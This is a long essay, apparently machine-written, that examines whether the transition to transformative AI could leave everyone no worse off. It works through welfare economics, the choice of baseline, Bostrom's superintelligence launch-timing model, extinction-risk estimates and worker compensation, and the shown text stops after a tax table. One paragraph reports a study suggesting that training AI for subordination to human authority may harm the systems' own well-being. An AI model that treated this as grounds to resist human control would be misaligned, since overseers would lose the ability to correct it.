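# Can the transition to transformative AI be made a Pareto improvement for everyone?

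## What a Pareto improvement is, and the argument that AI could be one

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The idea comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and economists use it to judge a policy without deciding whose interests matter most. Whether a change qualifies depends on the baseline, which is the situation it is compared with. Some writers on artificial intelligence have extended the idea from tariffs and taxes to the arrival of AI that can do most human work. They hope that people who want the new world could join it, people who don't could carry on as before, and the gains would compensate for any remaining losses.

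AI on that scale is usually called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. In his more detailed version, AI would qualify if it could perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that drives such a transition. The change need not be welcome, so surveillance systems and autonomous weapons count too if their effects are large enough. Economists have since taken up the term. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their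 introduction to the volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describe asking the participants at a September 2025 conference to assume millions of systems at or above the level of the world's brightest minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster. All these versions describe AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing nearly all the work people are paid for.

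The link with Pareto comes mostly from Eric Drexler, who argues from a model in which a vast growth in resources weakens the motive to fight over them. In a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) proposed aiming at "Pareto-preferred futures", which more or less everyone would strongly prefer. His 2024 essay of the same name describes outcomes in which "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off". The strict test for a Pareto improvement allows no exceptions, and in a world of eight billion people, an exception for one person in a hundred covers eighty million.

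### Three changes, three people

Suppose for now that three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, care only about income. The table gives their yearly incomes in thousands of dollars.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 20 | 170 | |
| Change A | 130 | 60 | 20 | 210 | Passes the strict test |
| Change B | 160 | 60 | 10 | 230 | Passes only if the winners pay |
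| Change C | 120 | 45 | 0 | 165 | Fails both tests |

Change A is a Pareto improvement because Ana and Ben gain and Carla's situation stays the same. It doesn't matter how the gains are distributed. If Ana's income rose a thousandfold and the other two incomes didn't change, that would also be a Pareto improvement.

Change B makes Carla poorer, so it fails the strict test. But the winners gain 70 and she loses only 10. If Ana gave her 15, the three would have 145, 60 and 25, and all of them would be better off than before the change. A change whose winners gain enough to compensate every loser, whether or not they do so, is a potential Pareto improvement. Economists also call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, recounts Kaldor's own example, the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt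 landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought it was enough to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landowners in full and still be better off. He considered whether to actually pay them a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

In change C, Ana gains 20 while Ben and Carla lose 25 between them. No payment out of Ana's gain could cover that.

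A situation is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement is possible. Such a situation can still be very unequal. If the three had a fixed 170 to divide, every division would be Pareto efficient, even the one that gives Ana everything, because any other division would leave her with less.

The difference between change B with the payment and change B without it is important for AI, because forecasts that AI will make the world far richer, even if they are right, support only the claim that winners could pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* objects that if the winners do pay, the strict test is enough, since everybody gains. If they don't, the losers have still lost, and the mere possibility of compensation is "a meager consolation".

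The potential test can also rank each of two worlds above the other, a logical fault that the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Suppose there are two goods, manufactures and land. Ana gets twice as much satisfaction from a unit of manufactures as from a unit of land, and Carla the reverse. In the first world there are two units of manufactures and one of land, and Carla owns everything. In the second there is one unit of manufactures and two of land, and Ana owns everything. After a move from the first world to the second, Ana could give Carla both units of land. Carla would be as satisfied as before, and Ana would still have a unit of manufactures, where before she had nothing, so the move passes the test. After a move back, Carla could give Ana both units of manufactures, which would leave Ana as satisfied as she was in the second world, and keep the land for herself. That move passes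 too.

This cannot happen when there is only one good, so it does not appear in the table. Feldman explains that it also cannot happen when relative prices stay the same, and applied economists generally have to hope that prices do not move too much. That hope looks weak for transformative AI. If AI made software and manufactured goods nearly free while land stayed scarce, relative prices would change a great deal, and anyone claiming that the winners could compensate the losers would need to specify in which goods and at whose prices.

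### Why people who disagree about values can accept the strict test

Anyone who prefers change B without any payment has to say that what Ana and Ben gain outweighs what Carla loses. Many nineteenth-century utilitarians thought this could in principle be measured by adding up people's happiness like weights. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's Nobel lecture (1999), describes how economists lost that confidence in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Economists still had each person's ranking of the alternatives, but rankings can't be added together. *Welfare Economics* (Waldmann, 2014) gives the example of two people and a chocolate bar. One can assign 3 units of satisfaction to one person and 300 to the other, but the numbers are arbitrary, so they can't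 settle who should get the chocolate.

The Pareto test requires no such sum, so people with very different values can use it. A utilitarian and a libertarian would treat Ana's 60 and Carla's 10 quite differently, and the libertarian might refuse to weigh one against the other at all. Change A involves no loss, so they have nothing to weigh. Agreement is broad but not complete, because an egalitarian may object that change A widens the gap between Ana and Carla. If Carla herself minds the gap, she is arguably worse off, in which case change A is not a Pareto improvement.

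The test also resembles a rule of unanimous consent, since if nobody loses, nobody has a selfish reason to vote no. Buchanan and Tullock make the link exact in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, by defining "better off" as what people voluntarily choose. We can then be sure a change improves things for a group only if every member agrees to it, and compensation means whatever payment secures that agreement. In their example, smoke from a factory chimney fouls the air of nearby houses. If the smoke does more harm than it would cost to remove, there must be some scheme both sides would accept, such as a tax on the householders that pays for the factory's equipment.

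But people may refuse a change even when they would be fully compensated for their losses. If change B needed Carla's vote, she might hold out for 55 even though she stands to lose only 10, because Ana would still be better off paying her than giving up the change. Among billions of voters, such bargaining could use up the gains. Buchanan and Tullock accept this point and conclude that rational people might unanimously agree to rules that allow some later decisions to be made without unanimity. A person could then consent to the rules and still lose from a decision made under them. So there are at least two claims someone might make about AI. One is that each outcome will leave everyone no worse off. The other is that everyone would have reason to accept the rules that produce the outcomes. The second is easier to defend but gives less protection to the people who end up losing.

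### The bias towards whatever exists

The standard complaint against the test is that it favours the existing distribution. In the table, moving from the starting point to B hurts Carla, and moving back hurts Ana and Ben. Neither move is a Pareto improvement, so a society that permitted only Pareto improvements would keep whichever of the two distributions it happened to have. How people acquired their holdings doesn't matter either. Freeing slaves without paying their owners fails the strict test, because the owners lose. Sen complains that the criterion "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues", and Friedman argues in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that, in practice, almost no change that affects many people is a Pareto improvement, so almost every outcome counts as efficient.

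One reply is that failing the test does not count against a change. Buchanan and Tullock point out that economists who stop at the Pareto rule do not usually call other changes undesirable; they just decline to judge them. An introductory text printed with *The Calculus of Consent* replies instead that early reviewers were shortsighted to think the book's stress on unanimity would preserve the status quo, since the book led to many studies of alternatives to majority rule. That seems to judge the rule by the research it inspired, which is beside the point. The first reply is better, and it limits what a claim about AI can mean. People who say that the transition could be a Pareto improvement need not oppose it if it falls short. They also have not shown that it would be fair, since a transition would pass the test even if it gave a few thousand people nearly everything new and left everyone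 else exactly where they are today.

### Better off by preference or by welfare

So far, income has served as the measure of whether people are better off, but it is a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of the Pareto principle use people's preferences and others use some notion of their well-being. On the preference version, people are worse off if they rank their new situation below their old one. On the welfare version, they are worse off if their lives go less well by some account of what makes a life go well, regardless of what they would say.

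People's preferences and their welfare usually agree, but advanced AI could make someone worse off by either measure and not the other. Suppose a woman wants an ordinary life in her own body among real neighbours, and someone secretly moves her into a simulation that she cannot tell from the original. If welfare depends only on how life feels from the inside, she is no worse off, even though by her own preferences she has lost nearly everything she cared about. A man might also freely take up an AI entertainment so absorbing that he neglects his health and his friends. His choice is evidence that he prefers it, but by most accounts of welfare his life has got worse.

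Proposals that let each person opt in to the new world rely on the preference version, since they treat the choice as evidence that the person is no worse off. This means nobody else has to decide what is good for that person. But people can choose badly because of ignorance or pressure, and the approach works less well for children, since other people choose for them.

A further difficulty is that people can have preferences about anything. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, observes that economists generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of preferences over states of the world, which include other people. By this definition, a man who would hate a world in which other people abandon biological life is worse off when they do, even if his own life doesn't change. Preferences about how others live are called external preferences, and Sen proved that respecting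 them can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. Economists have not always been clear about which preferences they mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Arrow's founding work on collective choice can be read as being about either people's tastes for their own consumption or their ethical views of the whole distribution.

### The argument

Using these distinctions, we can state the hope about AI as an argument from five premises to the conclusion that the transition to transformative AI can be a Pareto improvement for everyone.

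1. Against a fair baseline, nobody faces a worse prospect. This is false if building the technology puts people at a risk of death or dispossession that they did not accept and would not otherwise have run.
2. The gains are large enough to compensate every loser, and someone can deliver them. This is false if some losses have no price, or if the gains collect in firms and countries on which the losers have no claim.
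3. Anyone who declines can keep a life at least as good as before. This is false if that life depended on customers, neighbours or a social standing that disappear when other people join.
4. Only complaints about one's own life count. This is false if a deep objection to how others live is itself a way of being worse off.
5. The arrangement lasts. This is false if whoever upholds the payments and the right to stay out loses the power to do so, or the will.

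Premise 1 is about people's prospects because the dead can't be compensated. Suppose two people have 10 each, and a coin toss will leave one with 30 and the other with nothing. Both might accept, since the average is 15. Both gain when judged in advance, but one is certain to be worse off after the toss. Prospects are harder to judge when people disagree about the odds, as they do a great deal with AI. Forgoing the technology is also risky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likens launching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who is also in danger without the operation.

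Under premises 2 and 3, people can be kept from losing out either by paying them or by leaving their lives intact. The argument needs both, because money is little help to someone whose complaint is that the village has emptied, and a clerk who has lost a job gains little from a promise of non-interference. Many clerks may be in that position. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a study that found 7.2 million American workers with both high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs. In another study they summarise, workers in countries that import AI lose both jobs and purchasing power, as monopolistic suppliers take the surplus. Timing is also a problem, according to an essay on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, because the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions that would share the gains.

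Premise 4 is the only moral claim among the premises, so neither forecasts nor engineering could establish it. It is also hard to make the argument without it, because if external preferences count, the conclusion would be false if even one person hated the new world and no payment could make up for it.

As for premise 5, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most hopeful accounts describe a stable end state but contain little about the dangerous period before it, when it is still undecided who will hold power. The survey also identifies a problem that would remain after that period. A right to leave any community requires a body strong enough to overrule every community, and nobody can have a right to leave that body's authority, so even people who wanted no part of the new world would have to live under it.

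## Worse off than what? The baseline, the risk and who counts

Premise 1 compares people's prospects under transformative AI with a fair baseline, so testing it requires choosing one. Take Maya, who is 30 and earns $40,000 a year in an economy where incomes grow by 2% a year. At that rate, incomes double in 35 years, so without transformative AI she would earn about $80,000 at 65. Suppose instead that the technology arrives, she wants nothing to do with it, and her income at 65 is $60,000. The table shows whether she is worse off relative to each of four baselines. The incomes in its last two rows are hypothetical.

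| Baseline | Maya's income at 65 | With $60,000 she is |
|---|---|---|
| Life as it is today | $40,000 | better off |
| The future without transformative AI | $80,000 | worse off |
| Slower, safer development of AI | $100,000 | worse off |
| What she could live on if nobody owned natural resources | $5,000 | better off |

A promise that stayers can carry on as before suggests today's life as the baseline. Whoever makes that promise to Maya gives up little, because they can keep the growth she was going to get anyway. The promise is also unclear over long periods. Incomes that grow by 2% a year are about seven times higher after one century and 380 times higher after three, and a society that rich would hardly live as people do now. So someone who wants life to stay normal, and counts modest growth as normal, wants two things that eventually conflict. Ordinary growth would also have ended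 today's way of life by 2300, which partly answers any complaint from Maya's descendants that AI ended it. Anyone making a promise to stayers has to specify whether it protects today's way of life, the income stayers would have had, or both.

To judge whether a policy harmed someone, we usually ask how that person would have fared without it. This suggests comparing transformative AI with a future without it, but people forecast that future differently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who expected superintelligent AI to deal with threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Others expected AI to end humanity's control over events or drive it extinct. Two people could agree about everything AI would do to someone and still disagree about whether it left that person worse off, because one of them expects a nuclear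 war without AI.

There are also alternatives between full speed and no AI at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Its numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed in the model, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control of it. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first and then follow the same path up to a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a year's delay cuts the share needed for capability research from half to an eighth, and most of the rest can go to safety. If all the spare capacity goes to safety, the risk falls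 to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

This works only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, if it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule with a delay of a year or less can keep the danger near 1% a month. Nobody has measured that productivity. But if a slower path like this one is available, Maya could accept that AI leaves her better off than no AI would, and still object that rushing left her worse off than the slower path would have.

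The last row of the table comes from political philosophy. John Locke thought people could take things from nature as their own if they left enough, and as good, for others. Robert Nozick turned this "Lockean proviso" into a rule that nobody's acquisitions may leave others below a baseline. He applied the rule to later purchases too, so nobody may buy up the whole supply of something everyone needs. His baseline is roughly how people would manage if the resources had stayed unowned, which is a low standard. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian notes that he saw how hard the baseline is to define. Blincoe argues that even this permissive rule would require taxes to guarantee the poor a compensatory level of welfare.

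David Gauthier's version, in *Morals by Agreement*, forbids bettering your own situation by making someone else worse off than they would be in your absence. This is much more demanding for AI, because without the AI companies Maya would have $80,000 and no added risk, so Gauthier's baseline is nearly the same as the future without transformative AI. *Liberties, Not Rights* objects that the proviso can't achieve what Gauthier wants, since it would give people wide liberties to use materials and few rights against interference by others. In either version, the proviso tells us what Maya can demand from others, not whether her life goes worse.

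The future without transformative AI is the best main baseline, because "worse off" ordinarily implies that comparison. A slower transition is a useful second baseline, because a fast transition could leave everyone better off than they would be without transformative AI but some people worse off than they would be under a slower one.

### Prospects and results

Economists distinguish between judging a choice by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) and judging it by how things turn out (*ex post*). The transition will almost certainly fail the strict test *ex post*, because however well it goes, someone among eight billion people will die in an accident involving an AI system when they would otherwise have lived. The same is true of vaccines and railways, so anyone defending the claim has to rely on people's prospects.

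Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that improving everyone's prospects is not always enough to justify a choice. In their example, two boys, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them both one of two medicines. The first would leave each boy with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second would give one boy full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine offers both boys better prospects, with an average of 0.825 each. But Teresa cares especially about whoever is worst off, so she would choose the first medicine if she knew which boy would do worse under the second, whether it was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should therefore choose the first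 medicine even without knowing which boy it would be.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the argument doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Human extinction is close to that case, because everyone loses together. So prospects are a fairer standard for a gamble with extinction than for a gamble with people's jobs, or with a disaster that kills people in one country and spares another. A real transition would involve all of these gambles.

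Even then, a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined for this kind of reason. In the earlier coin toss, each player can expect 15, but "whoever loses the toss" can expect nothing, and that could be either player.

### A risk that reaches people who opted out

A rule of non-interference can't protect people who decline to use AI from a system that kills everyone. They also get less in return for the risk. Suppose Maya has 50 years left and wants none of the new medicine. An 8% chance of death at the start of the transition lowers her life expectancy by four years, and a 75% chance lowers it by more than 37. She is worse off unless AI adds at least as many years by protecting her from other dangers, such as war or pandemics. Premise 1 is therefore hardest to satisfy for the people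 who are supposed to be protected under premise 3.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström, a mathematician, accepts that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't carry over easily. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large project, but without one individuals can't opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call it informed consent. Häggström settles for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would make the decision more legitimate but not a Pareto improvement, since the minority would still bear a risk they had voted against.

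The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, the total risk of extinction would exceed 50%.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates whether and when launching superintelligence is worth the risk for people alive today, a focus he calls a person-affecting stance. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and ends ageing, people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries and live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Under these assumptions, launching immediately gives people more expected years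 of life than never launching if the risk of failure is below about 97%, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is then more than 40.

Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

A launch can usually be delayed rather than abandoned, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 80% chance of success, which lowers their chance of benefiting by two points. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile when the risk is about 20%. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk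 reaches (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *s*), where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, *m₁* is the rate after a success, and *s* is the rate at which the risk falls. For these numbers, the exact answer is 18.6%.

The table gives the best delays when the risk starts at 50%. Each column after the second keeps the previous column's assumptions and adds one. The third adds that a year of life counts for 3% less for each year it lies in the future, the fourth that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and the fifth that extra years matter less to people who already have many.

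| Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | With discounting | Life twice as good | Extra years matter less | Risk at launch (last case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | never | at once | at once | 50% |
| 1% | at once | 29.1 years | at once | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |

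If safety research makes good progress, the best policy under every assumption is to delay launch for several years. If it makes little or no progress, a modest change in how people value the future can change the best policy from launching at once to never launching. The model is least dependable in the cases where delay helps least, including those where its best policy is to launch with about an even chance of killing everyone.

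A further version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separates the time before the system exists from a pause between building and deploying it. Safety research would probably advance fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can first study the real system. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows further. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is usually between a few months and a little over a year, though it is 4.1 years in one scenario. If developers can also speed up the earlier stage, doing so is often best. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests also help, because developers can deploy early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails.

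The reason to hurry is that people die while we wait, so it weakens if fewer people are dying. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that death rates fall to the 1-in-1,400 level before launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years in one scenario, and to 14.9 years with less discounting. Medical advances from narrower AI could therefore make waiting more attractive to nearly everyone.

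### Why no date suits everyone

People with different amounts of life left have conflicting interests in when to launch, which Bostrom's averages don't show. His simplest model can be applied to a man who expects to live 10 more years and a woman who expects to live 60, with a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best date is then about four months away for him and almost 13 years away for her. If the launch happens on his date, each has roughly an even chance of reaching the long life. If everyone waits for her date, her chance rises to 70% and his falls to 24%, mostly because he will probably have died by then. The model also understates the gap because it gives each person a constant death rate. Hers is one in 60 a year, and a healthy young woman is much less likely than that to die next year.

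Launching on either date gives both people a far higher life expectancy than never launching. But moving the launch earlier or later between those dates makes one of them worse off, so no date in that range is better for both people than another. The claim that AI can be a Pareto improvement could be true of each of these dates, so it isn't enough to choose between them.

How much people want a very long life also matters. If the woman thinks 1,400 years of life would be less than about twice as good as an ordinary 60, the early launch leaves her worse off than no launch.

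*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges these conflicts. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait, so other things being equal they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. The opposite follows if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, but he rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. An old man may also prefer to wait for his grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom answers that young people care about their grandparents too, so these concerns may roughly cancel out.

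### Objections to the model

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of good years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. He added that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes, as if a planner were scheduling the operation. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand a world whose technology most of them already find opaque, and that the patient would still decide, with the calculation as advice. But the decision about superintelligence affects eight billion people, who can't each decide separately.

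Another commenter argued that the same stance would have told earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting stance the whole truth, and was working out the implications of one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. The commenter agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it means the model leaves out many living people's concern for humanity's survival beyond their own lifetimes.

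Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, many people would prefer the life they have now to the gamble, which would make them worse off by their own preferences. Bostrom does say his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret or military projects or becoming a permanent ban.

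According to a footnote, the risk in the model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. The arithmetic is the same, so a launch that was certain to kill 97 in every 100 people, chosen by lot, would leave everyone's prospects about as good as before if each survivor gained 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call that result acceptable. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection applies with full force here, because some people would now gain while the others died.

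Different assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to build transformative AI if the risk of extinction could not be eliminated. Their result depends on assuming a limit to how good life can be at any moment, so even enormous wealth can't make up for extinction. Without that limit, the gains can outweigh the risk. Bostrom attributes most of the gain to longer lives, and he cites earlier work by the economist Charles Jones in which lower death rates greatly increased the risk worth taking. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI would mainly make people richer or help them live longer.

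### How large is the risk?

Growiec and Prettner collected estimates, as of early 2025, of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Yann LeCun put it at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. The heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave estimates of about 10% to 25%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average of 9% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI accounting for about eight percentage points. That figure may be too low, since forecasters who wrongly predict survival can't lose points for it.

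These are guesses, and they don't all measure the same thing. The 75% in Gan's scenario, for example, is the chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of development at full speed, and losing control need not mean that everyone dies. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits, and he thinks developers should have to show that it is small. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for the danger, and suggests that such doubts may strengthen the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change instead.

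The disagreement matters less for some people than for others. Someone who values all 1,400 years equally would gain from an immediate launch under all these estimates except those close to 100%. A stayer who wants none of those years, and expects no protection from other dangers, would be worse off under every estimate except LeCun's. So even if the experts agreed on 10%, the launch would improve the first person's prospects and worsen the second's.

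### Who counts as everyone

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who don't exist yet. Including them is hard because the date AI arrives will affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, almost nobody alive under one arrival date would exist under another. A woman living in 2200 could not complain that an earlier or later arrival would have been better for her, since she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit discussed in 1984.

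For people not yet conceived, the Pareto test is therefore very easy to pass. A choice that leads to barely good lives in 2200 makes nobody worse off if the alternative was wonderful lives for different people. Extinction makes no future person worse off either, because there would be no future people. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a growing number of philosophers accept that it is permissible to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, while others have built "wide" views that avoid this conclusion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. Giving weight to possible future people requires a principle beyond Pareto. Children already alive, however, count in full under the Pareto test, and they have more to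 lose from haste than most people.

Animals can't choose to join or stay out, so only the welfare version of the test could cover them. Bostrom mentions animal suffering in passing, as one of the harms of the present world. AI might reduce it by making meat without animals, or increase it by making farms cheaper to run. The non-identity problem also applies to farmed chickens, which live for weeks, so those alive after the transition will be different birds from those alive today. A longer-lived animal such as an elephant could live through the transition and be made worse off by it, for instance if data centres and solar farms take over its habitat.

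AI systems may also have welfare, though nobody knows. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) describes two possible mistakes, mistreating systems that can suffer and making sacrifices for systems that can't. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on creating artificial consciousness until 2050. Most of these systems would not exist without the transition, so if existing is at least neutral for them, few would count as losers under the Pareto test here either. If some have lives worse than no life at all, they are losers, and there could be a great many of them.

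Protecting people might also conflict with treating such systems well. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on different sets of principles, including one for a virtuous agent and one for a subordinate agent. Training for subordination to human authority reduced the behaviour that would be most dangerous in a far more powerful system. It also discouraged the beliefs and dispositions that, on an Aristotelian account, help a rational agent live well, and it made the models easier for users to misuse. The experiment measured what models endorse and do, so it can't show whether they have any well-being to lose. If later systems do have well-being, the training that makes Maya safer could leave them worse off than different training would.

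## Whether the gains could compensate every loser

Premise 2 requires enough new wealth to pay for every loss and someone able to deliver the payments. If AI multiplied the world's resources by a thousand, money would hardly be scarce, but the people who held it might refuse to share. Drexler answers that after that much growth, nobody would have much reason to fight over shares.

### Why growth might weaken the motive to fight

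In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler imagines two parties that each hold half of all resources. The total then grows, and each party can either accept half of the larger total or try to take 90% of it. He measures value logarithmically, so every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it.

Suppose the total grows by a factor of *g*. A party that keeps its half gains ln *g*, which is 0.41 if the total grows by half and 6.91 if it grows a thousandfold. A party that gets 90% gains another ln 1.8, or about 0.59, and this extra amount is the same however much the total grows. So growth doesn't shrink the prize for greed. It raises what a party forfeits if a grab fails. If failure means a conflict that destroys the new resources and returns both parties to where they started, a grab with a chance *p* of failing pays only when

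(1 − *p*)(ln *g* + 0.59) > ln *g*.

The chance of failure must therefore be below about 59% if the total grows by half and below about 8% if it grows a thousandfold.

Enough growth can also leave the victim of a successful grab better off than before. If the grab cuts the victim's share from half to a tenth, the victim ends up with much less than before when the total has grown by half, but 200 times as much when it has grown a thousandfold. The victim breaks even at fivefold growth, and beyond that both parties have more than they started with. Growth doesn't help someone whose share falls to zero, which could happen to people who own little except their ability to work.

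These results depend on how the parties value resources. Drexler acknowledges in a note that logarithms don't quite capture his point, since most people would much rather go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which a grab is still worthwhile, under his logarithmic measure and two alternatives.

| How a party values resources | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
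|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | 71% | 44% |
| Every doubling is worth the same (Drexler's measure) | 59% | 8% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the one before | 47% | 0.04% |

If later doublings matter less, as the note suggests, hardly any risk is worth taking once total resources have grown a thousandfold. But if every unit of resources is worth the same, the highest risk worth taking never falls below 44%, however rich the parties become. A government that wants power over its rivals may value resources in roughly this way, and Drexler agrees that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

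The 8% figure also depends on the assumption that a failed grab destroys all the growth. Suppose instead that a party that tries and fails still gets 10% of the larger total. It then risks ln 5, or 1.61, to gain 0.59, so a grab is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 27%, no matter how much the total grows. Companies that lobby against a tax or move their profits abroad risk even less, since if they fail, they usually just pay the tax. Growth may therefore discourage wars without discouraging these other ways of avoiding compensation.

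Drexler adds that his argument depends on a single decision about a huge expansion. Seventeen successive increases of 50% would also multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but parties that looked only one step ahead would face the 59% limit at each step.

Both parties in the model are strong enough to make it dangerous for the other to seize the new wealth, but most of the people AI might hurt are not. A translator who loses her work can't start a conflict that destroys that wealth, so fear of conflict gives nobody a reason to compensate her, and her main leverage is her vote.

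### What it would cost to compensate workers

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) calculate which taxes would make AI a Pareto improvement for workers. They divide workers into three groups. AI can replace workers in the first group, such as translators and routine coders. Workers in the second, such as machine-learning engineers, can either build AI or do other skilled work. Those in the third, including doctors, teachers and many managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

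In this model, employers can either hire a translator or buy an AI system that does the same work, so translators' wages have to match the system's price, which falls as AI improves. Engineers' wages grow faster than the economy because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. Teachers' wages grow at the same rate as the economy, so teachers need no compensation.

The table applies Jackson and Kanik's equations to a simple case. One translator and one engineer each earn $50,000 when AI is just good enough to be worth using. Their work matters equally to production, and only engineers build AI. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, before tax.

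| AI's productivity | Translator | Engineer | Total | Smallest tax on the engineer that restores the translator's 50 | Tax that gives both the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | none | none |
| 2 | 35 | 71 | 106 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 212.5 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 505 | 9% | 50% |

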